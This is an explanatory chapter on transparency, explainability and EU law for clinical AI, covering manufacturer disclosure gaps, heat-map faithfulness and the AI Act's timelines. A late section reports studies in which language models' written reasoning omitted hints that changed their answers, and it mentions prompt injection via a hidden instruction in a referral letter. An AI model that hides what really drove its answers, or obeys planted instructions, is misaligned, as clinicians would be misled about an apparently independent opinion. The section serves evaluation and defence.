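An outsider can check a manufacturer's or hospital's evidence of robustness only if the organisation discloses it. The Guidelines place disclosure under transparency, the fourth requirement, which consists of traceability, communication and explainability. Without traceability and communication, nobody outside the manufacturer can tell how robust a clinical system is. Researchers disagree about whether the system must also explain its results.

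### Transparency in the Guidelines

Traceability means documenting the data, how people gathered and labelled them, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. The Guidelines justify this partly on safety grounds, because these records let people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent similar mistakes. ALTAI includes questions on whether the organisation logs the system's decisions and can trace each one to the data and model that produced it.

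For example, a hospital discovers that its X-ray software did not help to detect a lung tumour. If it has kept the image, the score, the threshold, the software version and a record of what appeared on the screen, it can distinguish between several causes:

| What the records show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The image scored well below the threshold | The model did not recognise the tumour | Report the case and look for similar misses |
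| The score was above the threshold, but no alert appeared | A fault between the software and the radiologist's screen | Repair it and search for other lost alerts |
| The software processed an older image of the patient | The archive sent the wrong file | Correct the archive and rerun the affected cases |
| The alert appeared, but the radiologist dismissed it | A human error, perhaps after many false alarms | Review the case and the rate of false alarms |

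The hospital can work all this out from its records without understanding how the model calculated the score. If it had no records, it would know only that someone had missed a tumour.

Communication begins with telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers should also inform practitioners or users about its capabilities and limitations, which "could" include its level of accuracy. ALTAI has a similar question, under technical robustness and safety, about whether users know what accuracy to expect. A manufacturer that keeps its error rates secret therefore falls short on both transparency and technical robustness and safety.

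Explainability covers the system's technical processes and the human decisions around it, such as why a hospital bought it and how heavily staff rely on it. If a system has a significant impact on people's lives, it should be possible to demand a suitable, timely explanation adapted to the expertise of the person receiving it.

The Guidelines connect explainability with robustness in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the passage on technical methods, they describe research on explanations as vital for deploying reliable technology. In the section on transparency, however, they acknowledge that improving either explainability or accuracy may reduce the other.

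The Guidelines also make an exception for "black boxes", models whose results nobody can fully explain. They accept other measures instead, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong result are.

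In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) conclude that the expert group considered explainability useful but not necessary. This is a fair reading of the main text, but the 2019 pilot list is more demanding. It includes questions on whether all users can understand the explanation of a result, and whether the organisation tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

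When requirements conflict, organisations have to justify the trade-off they choose, document it and keep reviewing it. A hospital that prefers a black box to a simpler model should therefore record how accurate both were on the same patients. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the hospital gained any accuracy by choosing a model it can't explain.

### What a hospital cannot check without disclosure

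A brochure describes software for finding lung cancer on CT scans as "92% accurate" and gives no further details. A hospital plans to scan 5,000 people a year, about 100 of whom have cancer.

If half the people in the manufacturer's test had cancer, an accuracy of 92% could mean a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 85%, or a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. The first system would miss one cancer a year at this hospital and flag 735 healthy people, while the second would miss 15 cancers and flag 49 healthy people. The hospital would need more radiologists for the first system, but it cannot tell from the brochure which one it is buying.

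The test population matters just as much, but the hospital cannot tell whether the test included heavy smokers with scarred lungs or images from the make of scanner the hospital uses.

If the brochure does not name the software version, even complete figures may describe a product that is no longer on sale. The hospital also can't match its software to published studies or reports of faults. A silent trial could provide some of the missing information, but it would be slow.

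### What manufacturers disclose

In January 2023, a public register listed 14 radiology AI products in class IIb of the MDR, the class for software whose errors could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health. For each product, one assessor searched for answers to 55 questions on the manufacturer's website, in the register, in the EU device database Eudamed and in open-access papers with a co-author from the company. A complete answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point.

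The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. The table shows how many disclosed at least some information on selected questions.

| Information | Products out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance in different demographic groups | 5 |
| Separate results for several sites | 4 |
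| Equipment that produced the training images | 2 |
| Uncertainty of the predictions | 0 |

The last row is the most surprising, because the Guidelines call for an indication of how likely errors are. Disclosure of limitations was also patchy, but some of it was useful. According to a paper on Transpara, the software later used in the MASAI trial, Western populations were overrepresented in the training data, which may explain the software's weaker results in an Asian setting. A hospital in Asia that read this would know to run its own test before using the software.

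The ten products with open-access papers scored at least 22.7%, while the other four scored at most 11.8%, so the ranking largely reflects which companies had published research. The scores also do not measure whether the information was correct. The assessor spent no more than ten minutes on each website and left out independent studies. The companies may also have told regulators and customers more.

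More recent reviews have found similar gaps. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* asked the makers of 16 products to confirm what their software was certified to do, and six did not reply. Public documents were too incomplete or ambiguous to settle some basic questions, such as whether one product could classify the nodules it found. Only 15 of the 60 published studies included scans from more than one manufacturer's equipment, which means many hospitals would find no results for a scanner like theirs.

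*Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) covers software that analyses images of tissue samples. Of 26 products on the European and British markets, 24 were self-certified, meaning that the manufacturers themselves declared that they met the rules. Public evidence matters more for these products because no outside body had examined them before they went on sale.

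Eudamed has been of little help. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a 2025 review of software that detects bleeding in the brain, reports that Commission representatives confirmed that the database lacked detailed public information on AI radiology products. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes a search for intensive-care products in which researchers could not search Eudamed directly because it did not contain comprehensive device summaries or statements of intended use. They had to look up products by name, search the scientific literature and visit manufacturers' websites.

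The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, but many lack essential figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, although this was an improvement on earlier years. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain.

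Reports of studies that test how doctors perform with a product should also describe the doctors. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) recommends that package inserts in Japan state the specialty and experience of the doctors who read the images in these studies. A tool that helped trainees may offer little to a specialist, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

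More disclosure helps only if readers can find what they need. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers. Participants saw the 12 section headings for the instructions that the AI Act requires, and chose where they would look for answers to questions such as which types of patient were underrepresented in testing. The groups had different priorities, and the headings did not always make clear where the information would be. Participants judged only the headings, so the study does not show how well people would understand a complete document.

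### Interpretable models and added explanations

Developers can make a system's results explainable in two ways. They can use an interpretable model, one that its intended users can follow directly, such as a points score or a short decision tree. Or they can use a black box and add a second algorithm that explains its results afterwards. Amann and colleagues point out that even simple types of model are interpretable only up to a certain size. A doctor can follow a score with five items, but probably not one with 200.

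LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a common tool for explaining black boxes. To explain an alert during an emergency call, it would repeatedly delete different words from the transcript, record how the predicted probability of cardiac arrest changed, and fit a simple formula to the results. If deleting "blue lips" lowered the probability most, LIME would highlight those words. For an image, it can produce a heat map of the areas that influenced the result.

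The simple formula approximates the model only for inputs similar to the one being explained. It describes correlations in the model's behaviour rather than causes of disease. A heat map may highlight part of the lung because the model has learned to recognise pneumonia, or because a tube is usually visible there in very ill patients.

Another type of explanation describes what would have changed the result. For instance, it might be that the system would not have raised an alert if the caller had described normal breathing. These explanations are easy to understand, but Amann and colleagues note that finding useful ones can be difficult and take a lot of computing power.

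### Does explainability reduce accuracy?

A study of pneumonia in the 1990s shows why a hospital might accept a less accurate model. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A system that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers couldn't see whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they chose a simpler model.

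*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) returned to the problem with a newer type of interpretable model. The new model was about as accurate as the black-box models tested, and it let experts see the asthma pattern and remove it. In this case, the original trade-off came largely from the techniques available at the time.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, generalises the point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, especially for data with meaningful variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Her argument applies more readily to a sepsis alarm than to software that reads mammograms, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Researchers have built interpretable models for images too, but Rudin acknowledges that these take more work.

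*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a case where an explainable component seemed to improve accuracy. A tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults combines a trained decision tree with rules based on British clinical guidance and interviews with a clinician. If the tree and the rules disagree, or if a patient shows signs of several conditions, the tool refers the case to a senior psychiatrist. The decision tree alone was about 85% accurate, while the combined tool was 95% and 93.6% accurate in two tests at a clinic. Some of this gain may come from referring difficult cases rather than from the rules.

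Comparing models alone also leaves out the people who use them. In a hypothetical ward with 100 sepsis patients, a black box might catch 85 of them and a points score 80, with the same number of false alarms. If doctors can see how the points score reached its result, they may notice that a missing temperature reading made it too low. If they catch eight of the 20 cases the points score missed, but only two of the 15 the black box missed, the total would be 88 with the points score and 87 with the black box. To document the trade-off properly, a hospital would need a study of doctors using each system.

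### Can thorough validation replace explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London gives the best-known argument for relying on validation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still use treatments whose mechanisms are uncertain. This is justified if careful studies show that a treatment works. London thinks the same standard should apply to AI, and he opposes giving up accuracy to get an explanation.

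The comparison with drugs has a weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but the revised Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems. Patients can respond differently to a drug too, but its molecule stays the same, while developers can update a model. London's argument therefore depends on validating each version in settings like those where hospitals will use it, and few products have been validated this way.

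Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, also base trust on reliability, which they would assess from tests of the software, analyses of its robustness, its track record and expert judgement. In their view, making a black box algorithm transparent would not establish that it can be trusted, because the algorithm used to explain it would also need justification. They add that a reliable result is not enough to justify a treatment, since the doctor still has to decide whether the treatment is right for the patient.

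*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) points out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's result, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the map highlights an area near the heart, the doctor has to guess whether the model responded to pneumonia, the heart's outline or a flaw in the image. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. The paper argues that explanations can still help developers find faults in a model, but that doctors should not rely on them to judge individual results.

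The pneumonia studies support this distinction. Zech and colleagues discovered, with the help of heat maps, that a network was using markers at the edge of X-rays to recognise hospitals. They could look for patterns across many images, which a radiologist with a single patient could not do.

Rudin agrees that doctors should not rely on explanations added to a black box. An explanatory algorithm that matches the black box in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases these are. But unlike London, she argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

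The asthma example is a strong argument against relying on validation alone. The misleading pattern would probably appear at other hospitals, because they also treat pneumonia patients with asthma intensively. A model could therefore pass external validation on stored records and still be dangerous once doctors used it to decide who goes home. A randomised trial might reveal the danger, but only after some patients had been exposed to it, and only if enough of them had asthma. Experts who inspected an interpretable model could find the problem before any patients were exposed.

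Validation also measures average performance, so it doesn't show whether an individual result is correct. If 90 of 100 alerts are correct, doctors may be justified in taking alerts seriously, but they don't know which ten are false. An explanation can help if it makes them more likely to dismiss false alerts than true ones. If doctors dismiss six of the ten false alerts but also six of the 90 true ones, they avoid six unnecessary treatments and miss six ill patients. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

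Other objections concern patients' rights. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so, they need to know how the system uses personal data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and health professionals. A hospital could provide much of this information through good documentation, even if the system is a black box.

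*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* also discusses work by McDougall and by Bjerring and Busch, who argue that black boxes conflict with shared decision-making. McDougall's main example is a system that ranks cancer treatments. If it ranks them by expected survival, it may disadvantage a patient who would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. Accuracy tests would not reveal this problem, because the system may predict survival accurately. The patient needs to know that the ranking is based on survival, but not how the model calculates it.

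### How the answer depends on the use

Amann and colleagues examined the dispute by imagining two versions of the Copenhagen system for recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls, one with explanations and one without. Two of them had initiated the system. They drew on four workshops with experts and compared the versions by reasoning, but did not test whether explanations would improve the dispatchers' work.

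Without explanations, they think only excellent results in robust randomised trials would justify widespread use. The tests would have to cover all dialects and accents in Denmark, including those of minorities, because dispatchers could not tell from the alert alone that a prediction was wrong. The system should make no prediction for a dialect it could not handle.

Such a trial can show that the system helps only if dispatchers act on its alerts, but they may not want to until a trial has shown that it helps. Amann and colleagues suggest a training course before the trial, covering how the system works, the existing evidence, what the performance figures mean in practice and how to respond to alerts.

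In the other version, the screen would highlight the words that triggered the alert. A dispatcher might then realise that a remark earlier in the call had become important, or that the system had reacted to something irrelevant. This could combine the system's higher sensitivity with the dispatcher's ability to rule out false alarms. However, the dispatcher would have to understand the explanation within seconds, and researchers would have to test whether it is accurate and useful. Some methods of generating explanations would also require access to the company's model.

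A system like this can support a dispatcher's decision without explaining its alerts. Amann and colleagues disagree, arguing that the dispatcher can only obey or ignore an unexplained alert. But a dispatcher who knows that most alerts are false can still treat one as a reason to ask again whether the patient is breathing, and the caller's answer provides new information. A blood test can support a diagnosis in the same way without an explanation of its result, as long as the doctor knows how often the test is wrong.

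The lack of explanations may have contributed to the dispatchers' low use of the alerts, but *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that nobody has investigated the reasons directly. It compares the Copenhagen system with three tools that do give explanations. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether validation could be enough in each case.

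| Use | Explanation provided | Could validation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising cardiac arrest by phone | None | Perhaps, since there is a clear outcome and little time to read an explanation |
| Detecting early Alzheimer's disease on brain scans | Heat map of brain regions | Only partly, since patients will want reasons for such a serious diagnosis |
| Diagnosing ADHD in adults | Clinical rules and questionnaire scores | Only partly, since clinicians need to explain the diagnosis or referral |
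| Advising on ethically difficult treatment decisions | Weight given to factors such as the patient's wishes | No, since there may be no objectively correct answer |

The last tool was a proof of concept, trained on 69 cases from the medical ethics literature. Its recommendations matched those of ethics experts in 75% of the test cases. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh a longer life against a better one. Patients and doctors would need to see which values led to a recommendation before they could decide whether they shared those values.

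Amann and colleagues conclude that each system needs its own assessment, based on who uses it, how quickly they have to act and what role it plays in the decision. They oppose both a general legal requirement for explainability and a ban on particular types of algorithm. They also insist that explanations do not replace clinical validation.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with output from a normal AI model, and others with output from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, give anyone aged 80 or over a high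 probability of pneumonia. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

| Help from AI | Correct diagnoses without heat maps | Correct diagnoses with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so participants could have noticed the problem. Yet accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points higher with heat maps (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may help a little, but they did not undo most of the harm from the biased model.

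The participants worked online and could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. Many may never have learned to read heat maps, so training might improve the results.

Explanations can also make doctors trust a system more without making them more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), 116 dermatologists diagnosed images of moles first without help, then with an AI system, and then with a version that also explained its results. The AI system improved their accuracy, but the explanations did not significantly improve it further. The explanations made the dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, which is welcome but becomes risky when the system is wrong.

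Interpretable models can have a similar drawback. Amann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used a transparent, easily understood model were less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they had too much information to process. Rudin's recommendation therefore also needs testing with users. Experts with time to inspect a model may find a dangerous pattern that a busy doctor would overlook.

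### Are heat maps faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its result. One test of a heat map is to scramble the model's weights. The model then no longer recognises the disease, so a faithful map should change considerably. Another is to train the same type of network again from a different random starting point and compare the maps.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) applied such tests to eight methods for making heat maps of chest X-rays. It also checked whether the maps highlighted the right areas and stayed similar across different types of network. Every method failed at least one test. The maps were worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained for that purpose.

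In the Alzheimer's example, researchers trained three networks to classify brain scans, and each was more than 82% accurate. LIME highlighted some of the same brain regions for all three, but also different ones for each. This can be confusing for a doctor, because it is unclear whether the networks relied on different regions or LIME's explanations were wrong.

If the networks did rely on different regions, some may have learned shortcuts that would fail at another hospital. If LIME was wrong, a doctor might reject a sound model or trust a faulty one. Evaluators could detect shortcuts by testing the networks on scans from other hospitals, but they would need to test LIME separately to find its errors.

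### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can explain their answers in fluent medical prose, which is easier to understand than a heat map. But they generate these explanations the same way they generate any other text, so an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer. They changed individual details in a question, such as a symptom or a fact about the patient, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then compared these effects with the factors mentioned in the explanation. On medical exam questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

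In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions came from general and scientific tests rather than clinical practice, and developers have since replaced both models.

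A similar problem could easily arise in a hospital. A referral letter might suggest a diagnosis of migraine, and the model might adopt it but write an explanation based only on the patient's symptoms. The doctor would then take the answer for an independent second opinion, although the model had mainly repeated the diagnosis in the letter. To check for this, an evaluator can remove or replace the suggested diagnosis in a set of letters and see whether the model's answers change.

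An explanation can be useful even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model advises against penicillin and cites an allergy, a doctor can check the patient's record for it. Reasons that doctors can verify are more useful than a general account of how likely each diagnosis seems. But the written reasoning may leave out what caused an error, so the hospital should keep the model's exact input, version and settings to help trace it.

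## How much of the requirement is now binding law?

Most parts of technical robustness and safety now have a counterpart in EU law, but as of December 2026, the binding rules on the safety and performance of clinical AI come mainly from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless a reform now before the European Parliament and the Council largely removes devices from their scope.

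### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

Recital 27 of the AI Act cites the Guidelines, but recitals explain the purpose of a law and create no duties of their own. The recital describes the seven requirements as non-binding "principles" and encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account. Its summary of technical robustness and safety covers coping with problems, resisting manipulation and minimising unintended harm, but leaves out accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

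As Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Act turns only some of these principles into legal requirements, and only for high-risk systems. The main provision, Article 15, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life.

| Part of the 2019 requirement | AI Act | MDR |
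|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Article 15: resilience against unauthorised attempts to change the system's use, output or performance | Annex I, section 17: information security and minimum IT security measures |
| Fallback plan | Article 15: backup or fail-safe plans as one possible measure; Article 14: a way to stop the system safely | Section 17: measures to limit the risks from a single fault |
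| General safety | Article 9: risk management throughout the system's life | Annex I: risk management, with risks acceptable when weighed against benefits |
| Accuracy | Article 15: appropriate level, declared in the instructions; Article 13: information for deployers | Section 15: sufficient accuracy for diagnostic devices, with stated limits; clinical evaluation |
| Reliability | Article 15: consistent performance; Article 10: data suited to the place of use | Section 17: reliability in line with the intended use |
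| Reproducibility | No direct counterpart | Section 17: repeatability |
| Continued monitoring | Article 72: monitoring after sale | Post-market surveillance |

### Where the law goes further

The 2019 assessment list lets a manufacturer measure accuracy first and then declare the result sufficient. Article 9 of the AI Act prevents this by requiring manufacturers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. If a manufacturer sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% for its lung cancer software and measures 84%, it can't simply lower the target. But the Act leaves the figure to the manufacturer, which could have chosen 80% at the start.

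The Act also restores the reference to separate test data that was dropped from the Guidelines after the consultation. It defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system, and Article 10 requires data that reflect the geographical and practical setting of the intended use.

Manufacturers must also declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's explanatory page *Article 15*. Article 13 requires them to disclose the circumstances that could affect performance as well. A hospital would learn more from this than from a brochure that says "92% accurate", but perhaps not enough. A manufacturer could argue that the relevant metric is the AUROC, from which the hospital could not calculate how many cancers the software would miss. Article 13 requires results for particular patient groups only "when appropriate".

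The AI Act is more specific about security than the Guidelines. Article 15 names the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. It does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a referral letter seems to fit its description of an input designed to make a model fail.

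### What stayed voluntary or changed its meaning

The Act treats a fallback plan as only one way to achieve robustness. Under Article 15, robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a manufacturer can choose other means. The Act does not require anyone to define the threshold for switching to the fallback, put someone in charge of it or rehearse it, although the 2019 list has questions on all three. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity does require larger healthcare providers to plan for backups and disaster recovery, but such a plan may cover restoring the servers without assigning anyone to watch for sepsis until they are running again.

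"Robustness" also has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in the Guidelines, where it is the heading that covers accuracy, reliability and security. Article 15 treats robustness separately from accuracy and cybersecurity, and uses it mainly to cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A manufacturer can therefore call its product "robust" in the sense of Article 15 without making any claim about how many patients it diagnoses correctly.

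Reproducibility has changed most in the move from the Guidelines to law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not mention it. The closest legal term is "repeatability" in the MDR. A sepsis model meets this requirement if it calculates the same score from the same data. The MDR ties repeatability to the intended use, so a language model that summarises records could probably vary its wording, but not the dose of a drug. The Guidelines' replication files have no public equivalent in either law. Both laws require the manufacturer to keep extensive technical documentation, but the manufacturer shows it to certification bodies and authorities rather than to researchers who want to repeat the work.

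The law also has no clear counterpart to the Guidelines' call for systems to indicate how likely errors are. Declared accuracy is an average, and neither Article 15 nor section 17 mentions calibration. Red teams, rewards for people who report faults, and the question about insurance also remain voluntary.

### What already applies under the MDR

Software with a medical purpose must comply with the MDR whether or not it uses AI. Section 17 requires developers to follow the state of the art in software development, including risk management, verification and validation. Manufacturers must also carry out a clinical evaluation, in which they specify and justify the level of clinical evidence the device needs.

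EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. For a sepsis alarm, the manufacturer would show that the measurements the alarm uses are related to sepsis, that the software correctly calculates the score from them, and that the score identifies patients with sepsis in the intended population. Data from past patients may be enough, as the MDR does not generally require a randomised trial for software. A notified body, the independent organisation that certifies devices, judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

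After a device is sold, its manufacturer must collect and analyse data on its performance and report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious ones. This monitoring could reveal a decline in the device's performance, but only if hospitals recognise and report its errors.

Article 72 of the AI Act imposes similar duties and adds a duty to actively check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. These include accuracy and robustness, so a manufacturer could not wait for complaints before checking them. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

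### When medical software is high-risk

Medical software is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the MDR or the parallel regulation on laboratory tests requires a notified body to assess the device. The MDR sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body.

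An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, so the Copenhagen system for recognising cardiac arrest would very probably be high-risk even if it were not a medical device.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm or software that looks for cancer on scans | Yes, because a notified body has to assess it |
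| App that predicts fertile days to help a couple conceive | Usually not, because it is typically in class I |
| Software that a hospital develops for its own patients under the MDR's in-house exemption | Probably not by the device route, because no notified body assesses it |
| System that classifies emergency calls | Yes, under Annex III |
| General chatbot without a stated medical purpose | Not as a medical device, even if people ask it about symptoms |

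The last case matters because the manufacturer's stated purpose largely determines whether software is a medical device. So the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested with members of the public would fall outside both Article 15 and section 17 unless a company offered them for diagnosis.

For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls, the developer may assess compliance itself. The Z-Inspection team worried that no authority had examined the Copenhagen system's safety, and the AI Act alone would not guarantee an independent examination.

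### How the two laws fit together

The official guidance is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers adopted in June 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national device authorities. It is not legally binding, and its introduction, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation.

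OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises the main answers. A device's class under the MDR determines whether a notified body is needed, and so whether the AI is high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act does not change the device's class. A manufacturer may use one quality management system, one set of technical documents and one assessment for both laws, as long as these fully cover the requirements of each.

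NSF's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on interplay between MDR, IVDR and AI Act* (2025) lists data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale as requirements the AI Act adds. For a sepsis alarm, the existing risk file would already cover missed cases and false alarms. Among other things, the manufacturer would also have to document which patients supplied the training data and design the alarm to help nurses notice when they rely on it too much.

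The guidance also covers changes that manufacturers plan in advance, according to *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Under the AI Act, the manufacturer of a system that continues to learn can describe future changes in its first assessment. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications that require a new assessment. This could greatly reduce paperwork for software that adapts to each hospital, but the hospital would still need to test its own version.

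A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool, takes on the legal duties of a provider, the AI Act's term for the company that develops or sells a system. The original provider must then supply technical access for testing and information about known limitations and ways the system fails. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a chatbot against such terms would have a provider's duties without the right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

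### The position in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cooley. For medical devices that qualify as high-risk under Article 6(1), the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

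The delay for these devices is one year. The industry federation FEDIL gives their original date as 2 August 2027, but the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe (2026) counts from 2 August 2026, when most other high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts specifying which AI Act duties may be limited because product law gives equal protection |
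| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses in Annex III, such as classifying emergency calls |
| Late January 2028 | End of an 18-month period in which existing notified bodies may assess AI systems under certain conditions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |

A system that classifies emergency calls and is also a medical device falls into both groups. The Omnibus clarifies that such a system follows the assessment procedure in device law. Its manufacturer would still be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

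Notified bodies also have little time. Their 18-month period ends about six months before the duties for devices begin, so those that want to assess medical AI under the Act in August 2028 will need a separate designation by then. To speed this up, the Omnibus allows a single application under both laws, but only where the device law provides for one.

Products already on the market have a further exemption. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppose two companies offer similar software for reading mammograms, one from May 2028 and the other from September 2028. The first could still sell its product in 2031 without declaring its accuracy under Article 15, while the second would have to comply from the start. If the first company retrained its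 model in 2029 and this counted as a significant design change, it would lose the exemption. The rule might therefore discourage companies from updating software whose performance has declined. The MDR would still apply to both products. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also required systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, to comply by August 2030.

The Commission's power to limit duplicate duties could also affect the content of the requirement, because it covers Articles 9 to 15. The Commission could limit Article 15 itself for medical devices if the MDR gives at least equal protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Section 17's rules on faults and information security might meet the first condition, but an MDR equivalent to Article 15's measures against poisoned training data would be harder to find. The power does not cover Article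 72, so the duty to monitor a system would remain.

### The proposal to revise the MDR

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to simplify the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests. The proposal would also change the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliament, Members' Research Service, 2026), moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the aim as making the device rules the primary framework.

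The move would have a large effect, because the Act's requirements on risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and robustness do not apply directly to products in Section B. They take effect only when the EU writes corresponding requirements into the law for each product.

The negotiators on the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but not medical devices. As of December 2026, devices therefore remain Section A products under the AI Act, and the Commission's proposal for them is not law. Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing and certification organisations, responded by warning of exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and in July Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported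 that their negotiations could begin at the end of the year.

### The unfinished standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the part of the law it covers. In May 2023 the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025.

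The standards organisations missed that deadline. The Digital Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the duties, and the law firm Cobalt says the standards were still under development after the change. Manufacturers of medical AI therefore had no finished set of standards to rely on for Article 15 when the new dates became law.

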